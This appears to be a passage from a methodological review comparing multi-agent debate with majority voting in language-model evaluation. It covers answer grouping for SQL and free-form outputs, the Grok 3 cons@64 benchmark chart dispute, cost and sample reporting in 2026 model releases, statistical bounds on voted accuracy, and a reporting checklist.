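With nearly the same compute, debate beat voting by 17.2 points (95% interval 12.0 to 22.8). Most of this gap comes from voting getting worse with every added vote, rather than from the advantage that the theory predicts. Each agent's evidence points to the wrong candidate, so voting makes the wrong answer more certain. Debate still did worse than guessing, and worse than debate with irrelevant messages.

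All five agents mentioned both of their private criteria in only 6% of the puzzles, and about 79% of the first answers named the wrong candidate. When an agent and its four peers all named the wrong candidate, the agent changed its mind only 4.4% of the time after reading the peers' real messages, but 63% of the time after reading irrelevant ones. The irrelevant messages probably did better because they broke up a wrong consensus.

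The test is narrow because it used one small model and an artificial puzzle. A more capable model might share evidence better. A second model, the 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, failed in a different way. On 50 puzzles, it scored 100% when given all the evidence and 0% when the evidence was split among the agents. It wrote 94% of its text as private reasoning that the other agents never saw.

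The top row of the table is the more important baseline in practice. If all the evidence fits into one prompt, a single model should read it. Several agents make sense when that isn't possible, for example because the material is too long or the parties can't share all of it.

### Outside checks and models with different errors

An outside check can help even if all agents have the same evidence. As with self-correction, a round of debate changes the average agent's accuracy by $(1-p)r - pd$, the wrong answers it fixes minus the right ones it breaks. Now suppose a program checks each proposed change, accepting a share $a$ of the good ones and a share $b$ of the harmful ones. The change in accuracy becomes

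$$(1-p)\,r\,a - p\,d\,b$$

If agents are right 80% of the time, a round that fixes 10% of wrong answers and spoils 10% of right ones lowers accuracy by 6 percentage points, because there are more right answers to spoil. Adding a check that accepts 90% of the good changes and 10% of the harmful ones turns this loss into a gain of 1 point. If the check accepted 22.5% of the harmful changes instead, accuracy would stay the same.

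The evidence for this in debates is limited. In an exploratory test on 80 Python tasks, where the evidence was split among agents and a program checked their work, debate scored 8.7 points above its placebo, with an interval from −1.3 to 18.8. A fair baseline would also have the program check its work, and as the previous section showed, running tests on separate samples can help a lot without debate.

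Debate might also help when agents make different errors, since one model may catch another's mistake. Ferreira and colleagues tested this with 80 teams of three different models. These mixed teams overturned a wrong first majority in 63.7% of cases, compared with 42.9% for teams of identical models. But their debates scored 1.04 points lower (95% interval −1.61 to −0.52) than the fair baseline, a vote over nine samples from the same three models. A second set of questions gave nearly the same result.

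Mixing models helped, but not through debate. In 19 cases on knowledge questions, a debating team of weak or mid-strength models scored at least 10 points above its best member. In those cases, debate beat that member by an average of 13.5 points, and voting beat it by 16.4. With teams of four different models, debate and voting were about equal overall, and debate had one significant win, by 2.8 points on MMLU.

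Prompting copies of one model to play different characters is an easier way to get variety, but it lowered accuracy. With three nearly identical characters, accuracy on GSM8K, MMLU and CommonsenseQA was 4.2 to 7.3 points lower than in a debate without characters. More varied characters reduced the loss on knowledge questions but didn't remove it.

A weak model can also lower a stronger model's accuracy. When Wunderlich and colleagues had Llama-3.1-70B merge proposals from the 8-billion-parameter version, it scored 52.9%, more than 11 points below its accuracy when it answered alone.

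## What changes when answers must be grouped before they can be counted?

Counting votes is simple when the answers are numbers or option letters, as in most of the tests so far. Formulas, database queries, programs and sentences are harder, because the same answer can take many forms. If five samples answer "Paris", "paris", "It's Paris", "Paris, France" and "Lyon", a program that compares the exact text finds five different answers with one vote each. Someone has to write a rule for which answers count as the same. That rule can change the score of a method, its voted baseline, or both, so it can create or hide a gain.

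### Rules for sameness

| Rule | How it works | A typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Normalise the text | A program removes differences in capitals, spacing and punctuation, then compares what is left | Separates "1/2" from "0.5" |
| Test mathematical equivalence | An algebra program checks whether the difference between two formulas simplifies to zero, or compares their values at several points | Merges $x$ and $\sqrt{x^2}$ if all the test points are positive |
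| Run the candidates | A computer runs each query or program and compares the outputs | Merges two queries that differ only on data the database lacks |
| Cluster by meaning | A program turns each answer into a list of numbers (an embedding) and groups those that lie close together, or a second model judges whether two answers mean the same | Merges "signed in 1919" and "signed in 1920" |
| Ask for the most consistent answer | A model reads all the samples and returns the one that agrees best with the rest | Returns an answer that few samples gave |

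Normalising text takes almost no compute, but comparing meanings with a second model can take a lot, since forty answers form 780 pairs. Comparing each new answer with only one member of each existing group takes far fewer calls, but the vote count can then depend on the order of the answers. Suppose two estimates count as the same if they differ by at most 0.5, and the samples are 10.0, 10.4 and 10.8. If 10.0 comes first, 10.4 joins it and 10.8 starts a new group, so the winning answer gets two votes. If 10.4 comes first, all three end up together and the winning answer gets three votes.

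Asking a model to pick the most consistent answer, as Loo did in the Gemini tests, avoids grouping. This can work for long texts that no program could compare, but nothing forces the model to count. It may instead return the answer it rates as correct, or the first one in the list.

### Five queries and two results

An invented company has four employees: Ana (Sales, salary 55), Ben (Sales, 60), Cem (Legal, 70) and Dora (IT, 50). The question is which departments have someone who earns more than 50, and a model writes five queries:

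| Query | Rows it returns |
|---|---|
| `SELECT DISTINCT department FROM employees WHERE salary > 50` | Sales, Legal |
| `SELECT department FROM employees WHERE salary > 50 GROUP BY department` | Legal, Sales |
| `SELECT department FROM employees GROUP BY department HAVING MAX(salary) > 50` | Legal, Sales |
| `SELECT DISTINCT department FROM employees WHERE salary >= 50` | Sales, Legal, IT |
| `SELECT department FROM employees GROUP BY department HAVING MAX(salary) >= 50` | IT, Legal, Sales |

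No two queries have the same text, so a vote on the text is a five-way tie. A vote on the results, ignoring row order, gives three votes to the list of Sales and Legal and two to the list that includes IT. The larger group wins, and the program can return any query from it.

Slightly different rules or data would change this outcome. BIRD, the database benchmark, ignores duplicate rows when it scores a query, so if the first query lacked DISTINCT, it would return Sales twice and still count as correct. But a grouping rule that counts duplicates would put that query in a group of its own, and the 3–2 win would become a 2–2 tie. If Dora earned 45, all five queries would return the same rows, and the vote would be unanimous even though two of the queries are wrong in general. Queries with unrelated mistakes can also end up in the same group if they both return an empty table.

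Two correct queries can even return different rows. *ReViSQL* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for any two papers by a certain author. Grouping queries by their output would split the votes for correct queries in this case.

Borchmann and Wydmuch (2025), in *Query and Conquer*, avoid the yes-or-no decision by giving partial credit for similar results. Their rule picks the candidate

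$$h^* = \arg\max_h \sum_{\hat h} c(\hat h)\, U(h, \hat h)$$

where $c(\hat h)$ is the number of samples that gave candidate $\hat h$, and $U$ is the similarity of two candidates. If $U$ is 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise, this is the ordinary vote. For queries, they divide the number of matching cells by the number of cells in the larger table. In the example, the two results share two cells out of three, so $U = 2/3$. Each of the first three queries scores $3 + 2 \times 2/3 = 4.33$, and each of the other two scores $2 + 3 \times 2/3 = 4$.

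The winner is the same here, but partial credit can make the largest group lose. Suppose three queries return only IT, two return Sales and Legal, and two return all three departments. These results score 3.67, 3.33 and 4.33 respectively, so the three-department result wins with two votes even though the IT-only result has three.

### How much does running the queries add?

Borchmann and Wydmuch tested their method on BIRD, with ten samples per question at temperature 0.7. They also took a vote on the normalised text with the same number of samples, so the table separates an ordinary vote from the use of execution results:

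| Model | One greedy query | Vote on text | Choice by execution results | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.9% | 34.3% | 43.6% | 62.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 44.1% | 45.4% | 51.7% | 67.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 55.0% | 55.2% | 57.1% | 71.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53.7% | 55.8% | 56.6% | 67.9% |
| GPT-4o | 51.6% | 51.6% | 52.4% | 62.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60.6% | 61.8% | 61.9% | 70.9% |

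For the two smallest models in the table, voting on text adds little, while choosing by execution results adds 6 to 9 points. A baseline with the same number of samples can therefore still be much too weak. If a new prompting method chose among its queries by execution results and the baseline voted on text, the method could gain 9 points even if the prompt contributed nothing. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the difference would be under 1 point.

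In the study's best-known result, the small model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored 54.8% with 30 samples, while OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 53.9% with one answer at about 30 times the cost. This comparison is fair for someone choosing the cheaper system, but it doesn't show which model does better when both can use voting and the database.

Part of the gain may come from discarding queries that fail to run, which can raise a score even without a vote. This matters most when the model often writes such queries. In PipeSQL, a newer dialect that models know poorly, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored 27.1% with one greedy query and 41.6% with ten samples and execution. Borchmann and Wydmuch attribute such gains to discarding the failing queries.

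Beskorovainyi (2026), in *How far do on-premises open LLMs get on Text-to-SQL?*, measured the value of error messages separately. The model wrote one query, and if it failed to run, the model received the error message and tried again, up to twice. On the 1,534 BIRD development questions, these repairs added 1.2 to 3.7 points for the Qwen and Llama models and used 1.1 to 1.5 times as many tokens.

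Voting barely changed accuracy in the same study. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B wrote five queries per question, repaired any that failed, and returned one of the queries that gave the most common result. This used about five times the tokens, and accuracy fell by 0.07 points (one question) in one comparison and rose by 0.13 points (two questions) in the other. Even repeating a greedy run with the self-hosted Qwen models changed whether the answer was correct on at least 0.2–2.5% of the questions.

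The same 32-billion-parameter model gained 2.1 points over a greedy query in Borchmann and Wydmuch's test, which included no repairs. Their breakdown of individual questions suggests that repairing failed queries would not have matched this gain, though it would have used far fewer tokens, because most of the improvements replaced a query that ran but gave a wrong result. The studies also used different prompts and numbers of samples. A direct test would compare their ten-sample method with a single, repaired query from the same model, ideally a small one, since small models gained the most.

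Running programs on well-chosen inputs can give a method even more information. Borchmann and Wydmuch also grouped Python programs by their outputs on each benchmark's test inputs, without using the expected outputs. On MBPP+, a set of short programming problems, the 22-billion-parameter coding model Codestral scored 62.4% with one greedy program and 72.4% with ten samples. But test writers choose inputs that expose mistakes, and someone with a new problem may not have such inputs. A baseline for this method should group its own programs by their outputs on the same inputs.

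Running candidates can also damage the test. In the first version of Beskorovainyi's study, the program had permission to change the databases. Some CodeLlama queries altered the tables, and later queries ran on the altered tables. The first version also scored results with a stricter comparison than BIRD's. For the 20 runs that Beskorovainyi kept, switching to undamaged databases and the official comparison raised scores by 3.6 to 5.5 points, more than many methods gain from voting.

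### When a second model does more than group

*CSC-SQL* (Sheng and Xu, 2025) groups queries by their results and takes one from each of the two largest groups. If these disagree, a second model receives both queries and their results and writes eight new queries, and a vote among those eight decides the final answer. Sheng and Xu report gains of 0.72 to 5.54 points over plain voting on execution results with the same number of first-stage samples.

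The sample counts are equal only in the first stage. The table compares CSC-SQL with a vote that has at least as many samples in total, using Qwen2.5-Coder-7B without further training:

| First-stage samples | Most outputs CSC-SQL can use | CSC-SQL | Lead over a vote with the same first-stage samples | Larger vote | Lead over the larger vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 59.6% | 1.3 points | 63.4% (16 samples) | −3.7 points |
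| 8 | 16 | 64.3% | 2.1 points | 63.4% (16 samples) | 0.9 points |
| 16 | 24 | 66.4% | 3.1 points | 63.8% (32 samples) | 2.6 points |
| 32 | 40 | 67.5% | 3.7 points | 64.5% (64 samples) | 3.1 points |

The small lead becomes a clear deficit with four first-stage samples, but most of the lead remains with 16 or more, because plain voting has nearly stopped improving by then. Extra samples therefore can't explain the larger gains.

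Training might explain part of them. The second model learned from BIRD training questions with known answers, while the first model in these rows did not. When Sheng and Xu trained the first model too, CSC-SQL with 16 first-stage samples still beat a 32-sample vote by 2.4 points (68.3% against 65.9%). So the second model does seem to help, but by rewriting queries rather than by counting votes better.

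ReViSQL groups queries by their results and uses a second model, the version from before the SQL training, to judge whether each group meets all the conditions in the question. Only groups that pass can win the vote, unless none pass.

The judging step can overturn a very large majority. One question asks for black cards from a trading-card game, and the answer key expects cards whose colour is exactly "B". In 93.8% of its queries, the model instead searched for any card whose colours include B. A plain vote would almost always return the wrong result, but the judge can remove the group of answers those queries produced. Comparing the judge's results with a plain vote over the same groups would show how much the judge adds.

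### When no answer has a majority

A vote also needs a rule for ties and for cases where no two answers match. The program can choose at random, take the earliest of the tied answers, draw more samples or return nothing. If all samples are independent and come from the same model with the same settings, taking the earliest is as accurate on average as choosing at random. This no longer holds if the first answer comes from greedy decoding, because the rule then favours that answer. Beskorovainyi took the earliest candidate and left the greedy one out of the vote.

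In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, this rule decided whether debate appeared to help. Part of the study compares a debate among three agents with a vote over three separate samples on 98 factual questions with free-form answers. The vote counted two answers as the same only if their text matched, and on 23–58% of the questions, depending on the model and condition, no answer had a majority. The researchers tried two rules for these cases, counting them as wrong or returning the first sample. These are the results when no agent had received false information:

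| Model | One sample | Vote, no majority counts as wrong | Vote, no majority returns the first sample | Debate | Debate's lead over each vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 53.3% | 39.8% | 53.1% | 51.0% | +11.2 or −2.0 points |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 42.4% | 31.6% | 45.9% | 48.0% | +16.3 or +2.0 points |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.7% | 39.8% | 52.0% | 54.1% | +14.3 or +2.0 points |

Under the stricter rule, debate appears to win by a wide margin with every model. For Llama, the 95% interval for the gain is 4.1 to 19.4 points. When the vote falls back on the first sample, Llama's gain becomes a small loss (95% interval −8.2 to 3.1 points), and the other two gains shrink to 2 points, with intervals that include zero. The researchers use the first-sample rule for their main results and report results under both rules.

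The stricter vote was 11 to 14 points less accurate than a single sample because it treated correct answers in different words as disagreement. The scoring program accepted any response that contained the right answer or a known alternative name, so three such answers would each have scored as correct, but together they counted as a failed vote.

Debate's procedure made it easier to settle on an answer. Its agents voted by choosing from a numbered list of final answers, so an agent could support an answer that another had worded. A tied debate also continued for another turn, up to a limit of five, while a tied vote got no extra samples. The first-sample rule removes the penalty, but some imbalance remains because the rule returns a single sample on questions without a majority, so voting can't improve accuracy there. Grouping the answers by meaning might raise the baseline further and reduce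 debate's remaining leads.

Returning nothing is reasonable when a wrong answer does more harm than no answer, but it makes accuracy harder to compare. Suppose a method answers 70 of 100 questions and gets 56 right, while a baseline answers all 100 and gets 60 right. The method is right on 80% of the questions it answers but only 56% of all questions, so it is 20 points ahead or 4 points behind, depending on how the researcher counts the missing answers. A fair comparison lets both systems abstain and measures their accuracy when they answer the same share of questions.

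### Using the same rules on both sides

The earlier advice to give both sides the same tools and counting rules also applies to grouping, missing answers, database access and the chance to repair failed queries. If a model groups the answers, its calls count towards the compute budget. When a tie gives the method another round, the baseline can draw more samples using a similar amount of extra compute.

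None of these rules may use the answer key to group samples. Suppose three samples give the right answer in three different wordings, and four give the same wrong answer in four wordings. A program might compare each sample with the answer key, put the three matches in one group, and group the rest by exact text. The right answer then wins with three votes against one for each wrong wording. A rule that merges different wordings of the same answer, whether right or wrong, would also put the four wrong samples in one group, and the right answer would lose 4–3.

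Less obvious hints can have a similar effect. The ReViSQL training data labels each question by whether row order matters and whether any suitable subset of rows is enough. These labels are useful for training, but a vote on test questions should not use them, because they come from experts who have studied the correct query.

Researchers should also report single-sample accuracy separately, as Zhu and colleagues do for their main idea of training on corrected data. SQL experts found errors in 61.1% of the training examples they checked. Correcting the data raised the accuracy of a single greedily decoded query by 8.2–13.9% under the same training algorithm.

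ReViSQL's claim to match human experts depends on choosing among many candidates. On a corrected set of about 500 BIRD questions, its larger model scored 88.4% with five candidates, at about $0.04 per question, and 93.2% with 129 candidates, at about $0.99. The paper compares this with a human score of 92.96%, which is about one question lower but comes from the original BIRD benchmark rather than the corrected set.

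## What should a published score say about its samples?

Company announcements often give only one score per model for a test, with at most a short label for the number of samples used. In February 2025, a chart like this started a public dispute between employees of two AI companies.

### The Grok 3 chart

In xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025), Elon Musk's AI company reported that its new model Grok 3 scored 93.3% on AIME 2025, then a week old. A label in brackets, cons@64, told readers that this was a vote over 64 samples. Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* has the other scores. OpenAI's small reasoning model o3-mini-high, which appeared as the rival, had no vote:

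| Model | One sample | 64 votes | Gain from voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 77.3% | 93.3% | 16.0 points |
| Grok 3 mini | 82% | 90.8% | 8.8 points |
| o3-mini-high | 86.6% | not given | unknown |

Grok 3's voted score is 6.7 points above o3-mini-high's single-sample score. With one sample each, Grok 3 is 9.3 points behind, so its lead comes entirely from voting, which adds 16.0 points. Grok 3 mini's 4.2-point lead also depends on voting, which adds 8.8 points to a single-sample score 4.6 points below o3-mini-high's. Voting also reverses the order of xAI's two models, since Grok 3 mini scores higher than Grok 3 with one sample but lower with 64.

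Readers can't work out o3-mini-high's missing entry from the others, because voting removed about half of Grok 3 mini's errors but 70% of Grok 3's. If we guess that it would have removed half of o3-mini-high's errors, that model would have scored about 93%, level with Grok 3.

The single-sample comparison doesn't settle which model is better either. Grok 3's 9.3-point deficit is only about 1.6 times the 5.8-point standard error estimated earlier for AIME's 30 questions.

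Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, rejected the criticism. "We just used the same method you guys used", he told OpenAI's employees, according to LatestLY's *Grok 3 Benchmarks Misleading*. He had a point about the style of the chart. In OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which introduced o1, solid bars show single-sample scores and a shaded part on top shows the vote over 64 samples. But OpenAI gave both scores for every model in that comparison:

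| Model | AIME 2024, one sample | AIME 2024, 64 votes | GPQA Diamond, one sample | GPQA Diamond, 64 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% | 50.6% | 56.1% |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 56.7% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% | 77.3% | 78.0% |

A reader can compare any two of these models on equal terms. On GPQA Diamond, o1 is 4 points ahead of o1-preview with one sample and 0.3 points behind with voting over 64 samples. Someone who saw only the voted scores would conclude that o1 was no better at science than o1-preview.

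Data Phoenix points out that in another OpenAI chart, only the older model used voting. OpenAI wanted to show that one answer from o3-mini-high beat even a 64-sample vote by o1 at its medium setting. This unequal comparison is harmless as long as voting helps the older model, because the new model then wins despite a handicap. In xAI's chart, the competitor had the handicap.

OpenAI's article also reports that o1 reached 93% on AIME 2024 with 1,000 samples per question and a trained scoring model to choose among them. Comparing that score with GPT-4o's single-sample 9.3% would be misleading, because it suggests a gain of about 84 points when the two models are 65 points apart with one sample each.

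OpenAI reported selection more carefully for a programming contest. A specially trained version of o1 could make 50 submissions per problem, chosen from many candidate programs, and scored 213 points. Submitting 50 candidates at random would have scored 156 on average. Both figures use the same model and the same number of submissions, so the 57-point difference comes from the selection method.

### What the labels left out

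Even with the label cons@64, some details of xAI's scores are hard to reconstruct. AIME has two halves of 15 questions each. The 86.6% for o3-mini-high is an average over both halves, while 93.3% could be 28 right answers out of 30 or 14 out of 15. Grok 3 mini's 90.8% doesn't match a whole number of right answers out of either 15 or 30. It may be an average over several 64-sample votes, or include partial credit for ties.

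xAI also cited Grok 3 mini's 95.8% on AIME 2024 as evidence of cost-efficient reasoning, with no number of samples in the text. If that score came from a 64-sample vote as well, each question cost about 64 times as much as a single answer, which would rather weaken the claim.

Outsiders could not fill these gaps at launch. *Go Grok Yourself*, a review published that week, notes that there was no model card (a technical report on a model and its tests) and that nobody had API access. An API lets a program send a model thousands of questions, and without one it is impractical to draw 64 samples for each of 30 questions.

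When xAI released its next model, Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities* avoided the problem by using only results from independent testers. Epoch AI, a research group, combined its own runs with those of MathArena, which tests models on recent maths competitions and was the source of o3-mini-high's 86.6%. Grok 4 scored 88% on the combined measure, compared with 85% for the previous best models. Epoch AI called this a small step forward.

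### Leaderboards need a column for candidates

Leaderboards have the same problem on a larger scale, because they rank systems from many teams that sample differently. In July 2024, the leaderboard for BIRD, *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*, had columns for model size and for whether a system used the hints that come with each question, but not for how many queries the system wrote before choosing one.

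GPT-4 alone scored 54.89% on BIRD's test questions, and seven named systems built on it scored between 55.90% and 65.45%. Their leads of 1 to 10.6 points may come from better prompts, choosing among more candidates, or a newer version of GPT-4, but the table doesn't separate these effects. BIRD also ranks systems by efficiency, but that score measures how fast the finished query runs, not how much work went into writing it.

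Sorting entries into broad classes by number of candidates would only partly solve this. A class for one to seven candidates, for example, would group single answers with seven-sample votes. On the invented 70/30 benchmark, the plain model scores 0.54 with one sample and 0.584 with seven, so a team could gain 4.4 points without leaving the class. A table can list the exact number of candidates instead, which takes up no more room than the name of a class.

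A published score is more useful with the cost listed beside it. ARC Prize's *Which AI reasoning model is best* lists a cost per task next to each score on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. It recommends different models for users who want the highest accuracy and for those who want a good balance of accuracy and cost. Cost can vary greatly with the number of samples. An early version of OpenAI's o3 took the ARC-AGI test once with 6 samples per task and once with 1,024, and the larger run used 172 times as much compute.

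### Company reports and independent tests in 2026

Anthropic now routinely reports averages over repeated runs. Its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 gives averages over five trials unless it notes otherwise, according to Digital Applied (2026). This is avg@5, which involves no vote. Anthropic took competitors' scores from those companies' own reports and did not rerun them, so a comparison table can still mix different numbers of trials, effort settings and tools.

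Results from systems with several agents also appear separately. R&D World (2026), which collected figures from the same card, separates single-agent and multi-agent scores for BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web.

Some scores now come from more than one model. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but when a task triggers one of Fable's safety filters, the older Claude Opus 4.8 takes over partway through. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, this happened in 20.9% of Fable's trials. Fable scored 84.3% and Mythos 88.0%. Anyone who uses Fable's score as a baseline has to say that it comes from a mixture of two models.

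Anthropic published error margins for at least one test of the next version, Fable 5.1. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests models on scientific investigations, Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% and Fable 5 scored 24.7%. Vellum reports standard errors of 3.5 to 4.5 points per model. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is at most 6.4 points, and the 27.9-point gain is more than four times that. Neither chance nor a modest difference in the number of trials could explain the gain.

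xAI's practice has changed too. For Grok 4.6, released in August 2026, the company published a table of ten benchmarks and four models. Onyx Digital Intelligence's *The table was honest* found that competitors had the best score on seven of the ten. A footnote explains that each competitor's score is the best one available, whether the competitor reported it or someone else did.

This rule favors rivals, which makes an unfair win for xAI less likely. But it could also put a voted score in a column of single-sample scores, so the table is less useful for judging how large any difference is.

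Independent testers publish much more about cost than the companies did in 2025. For the newest Claude model, released in November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* puts these figures next to its score of 65 on the firm's combined index:

| Resource | Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting |
|---|---|
| Cost per task | $26.54 |
| Time per task | 44.1 minutes |
| Tokens written, whole index | 275 million |
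| Tokens read, whole index | 28.3 billion |
| Price per million tokens | $8 read, $40 written |
| Discount for stored prompts | 98% |

The model processed about 100 input tokens for every token it generated, so counting only generated tokens would leave out nearly all of the text it processed.

The bill depends heavily on prompt caching. At the listed prices, the written tokens cost $11,000. The tokens read would cost about $226,000 at full price, but about $4,500 if the caching discount applied to all of them.

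Time also depends on which mode the buyer chooses. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a fast mode that writes up to 2.5 times as quickly for twice the price per input token. A reported time means little unless the mode is reported with it.

### What can a reader recover from incomplete records?

Many stored results record only how many of the sampled answers to each question were right. As the earlier pool of 20 answers showed, these counts narrow the range of possible voted scores but usually don't determine the exact score.

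Suppose a pool has $n$ answers to a question, $c$ of them right, and $k$ answers drawn at random get to vote. Let $R$ be the number of right answers among the $k$. Its probabilities follow from counting subsets:

$$P(R=r) = \binom{c}{r}\binom{n-c}{k-r} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The voted score is lowest when all the wrong answers agree. The right answer then needs more than half of the votes, or exactly half and a lucky tie-break. Gui and colleagues write this limit as

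$$L = P(R > k/2) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(R = k/2)$$

The score is highest when all the wrong answers differ. Two right votes are then enough to win, and a single right vote ties with the $k-1$ wrong ones, so it wins one time in $k$. For two or more votes, the upper limit is

$$B = P(R \ge 2) + \tfrac{1}{k}P(R = 1)$$

If a pool of ten answers contains four right ones, there are 120 ways to choose three of the ten to vote. Of these subsets, 4 contain three right answers, 36 contain two, 60 contain one and 20 contain none. Voting accuracy is $40/120 = 33.3\%$ if the wrong answers all match, and $(40 + 60/3)/120 = 50\%$ if they all differ and ties are broken at random. Single-sample accuracy is 40%, which lies between these limits, so we can't tell from these records whether voting helps.

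Knowing the number of answer options narrows the range. With four options there are only three possible wrong answers, and the voted score is highest when the six wrong samples spread evenly over them, two on each:

| Votes | All wrong answers agree | Wrong answers spread over three options | All wrong answers differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33.3% | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| 5 | 26.2% | 59.5% | 78.6% |

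For a multiple-choice question with four options, a five-sample vote is right between 26.2% and 59.5% of the time. The range is still wide, but its upper end is well below 78.6%.

Unreadable answers can widen the range again. If they are left out of the vote but the log marks them as wrong, all six "wrong" answers might be unreadable. One right vote would then be enough to win, and the upper limit becomes $P(R \ge 1)$, which is 83.3% with three votes and 97.6% with five. Recording how many answers were unreadable takes almost no effort. On SuperGPQA, Gui and colleagues found that this count and the number of options together cut the width of the range by more than half.

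A reader may care more about whether extra votes help than about the score itself. In the ten-answer example, going from three votes to five could change the score by anywhere from −7.1 to +28.6 points. This range comes from checking every way in which the six wrong answers could match, and using the same one for both vote sizes. Subtracting the limits for three votes from those for five gives a wider range, −23.8 to +45.2 points, because it lets the same wrong answers all agree for one vote size and all differ for the other, which is impossible.

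In that example the extremes still occur when the wrong answers all agree or all differ, but this isn't always so. With seven answers, two of them right, going from three votes to all seven lowers accuracy by 14.3 points if the five wrong answers all agree. If only three of them agree and the other two differ, accuracy falls by 27.6 points, because the right answer had a better chance with three votes and still loses with seven. A program therefore has to check the cases in between. Gui and colleagues did this for the change from 9 to 17 votes, and the range on SuperGPQA shrank by a median of 77.7% compared with subtracting the separate limits.

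All these limits assume that every right answer is put in the same group. They fail for free-form answers if the grouping rule separates "Paris" from "Paris, France". Calculating them also requires a count for each question, so a benchmark's average score is not enough.

### What to report

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi has released a seven-item checklist, an evaluation card and software for comparisons between several agents and one. The record below is based on the resource rules in that paper and on the details that changed results in earlier sections. The example is invented, but it includes the debate with three agents and three rounds, which used as many tokens as 18 ordinary samples.

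| What to report | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Samples per question, and the pool behind each score | Baseline: 18 votes from a pool of 64; debate: three agents, three rounds |
| Temperature and length limit | 0.7 and 4,096 tokens per answer, both systems |
| Grouping, ties and unreadable answers | Numbers compared after normalisation; ties broken at random; unreadable answers cast no vote |
| Single-sample scores | Plain model 60%; debate's first answers 60% on average |
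| Voted scores | Plain model 66% with 3 votes, 70% with 18; debate 68% |
| Tokens read and written per question | Baseline 1,800 and 5,400; debate 4,500 and 2,700; none cached |
| Model calls | Baseline 18; debate 9 |
| Price | Both token counts multiplied by the provider's rates on the test date |
| Time | Longest chain of answers: baseline 300 tokens, debate 900; all independent calls in parallel |
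| Tools and outside checks | None |
| Resource held equal | Total tokens, chosen before the test |
| Questions and uncertainty | 500 questions; debate minus baseline −2.0 points, 95% interval −4.7 to 0.7 |
| Stored answers | Every extracted answer with its group, its mark and its token counts |

The plain model's score appears at two vote sizes because the debate's apparent gain of 8 points over a single answer has three parts. Voting over three first answers contributes 6 points, and spending the debate's remaining tokens on more votes would add another 4. The exchange between agents contributes −2 points ($8 = 6 + 4 - 2$).

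Researchers should report how long a method took and how they measured that time. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi allows either the sum of all call times or the time along the longest chain of calls, as long as the researcher says which one it is and how many calls ran at once. In the example, the debate would take less time by the sum, since it generates half as many tokens, but the vote would take less time by the longest chain.

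The last row matters most for anyone who wants to check the result. With only right and wrong marks, the limits described above would remain. Stored answers allow an exact calculation, even when a group mixes right and wrong answers. If three of the five answers in the winning group are right and the vote returns one of the five at random, its average score is 0.6. Readers can also use the stored answers to compute the score under a different tie rule, or with eight votes instead of 18, without calling a model again.
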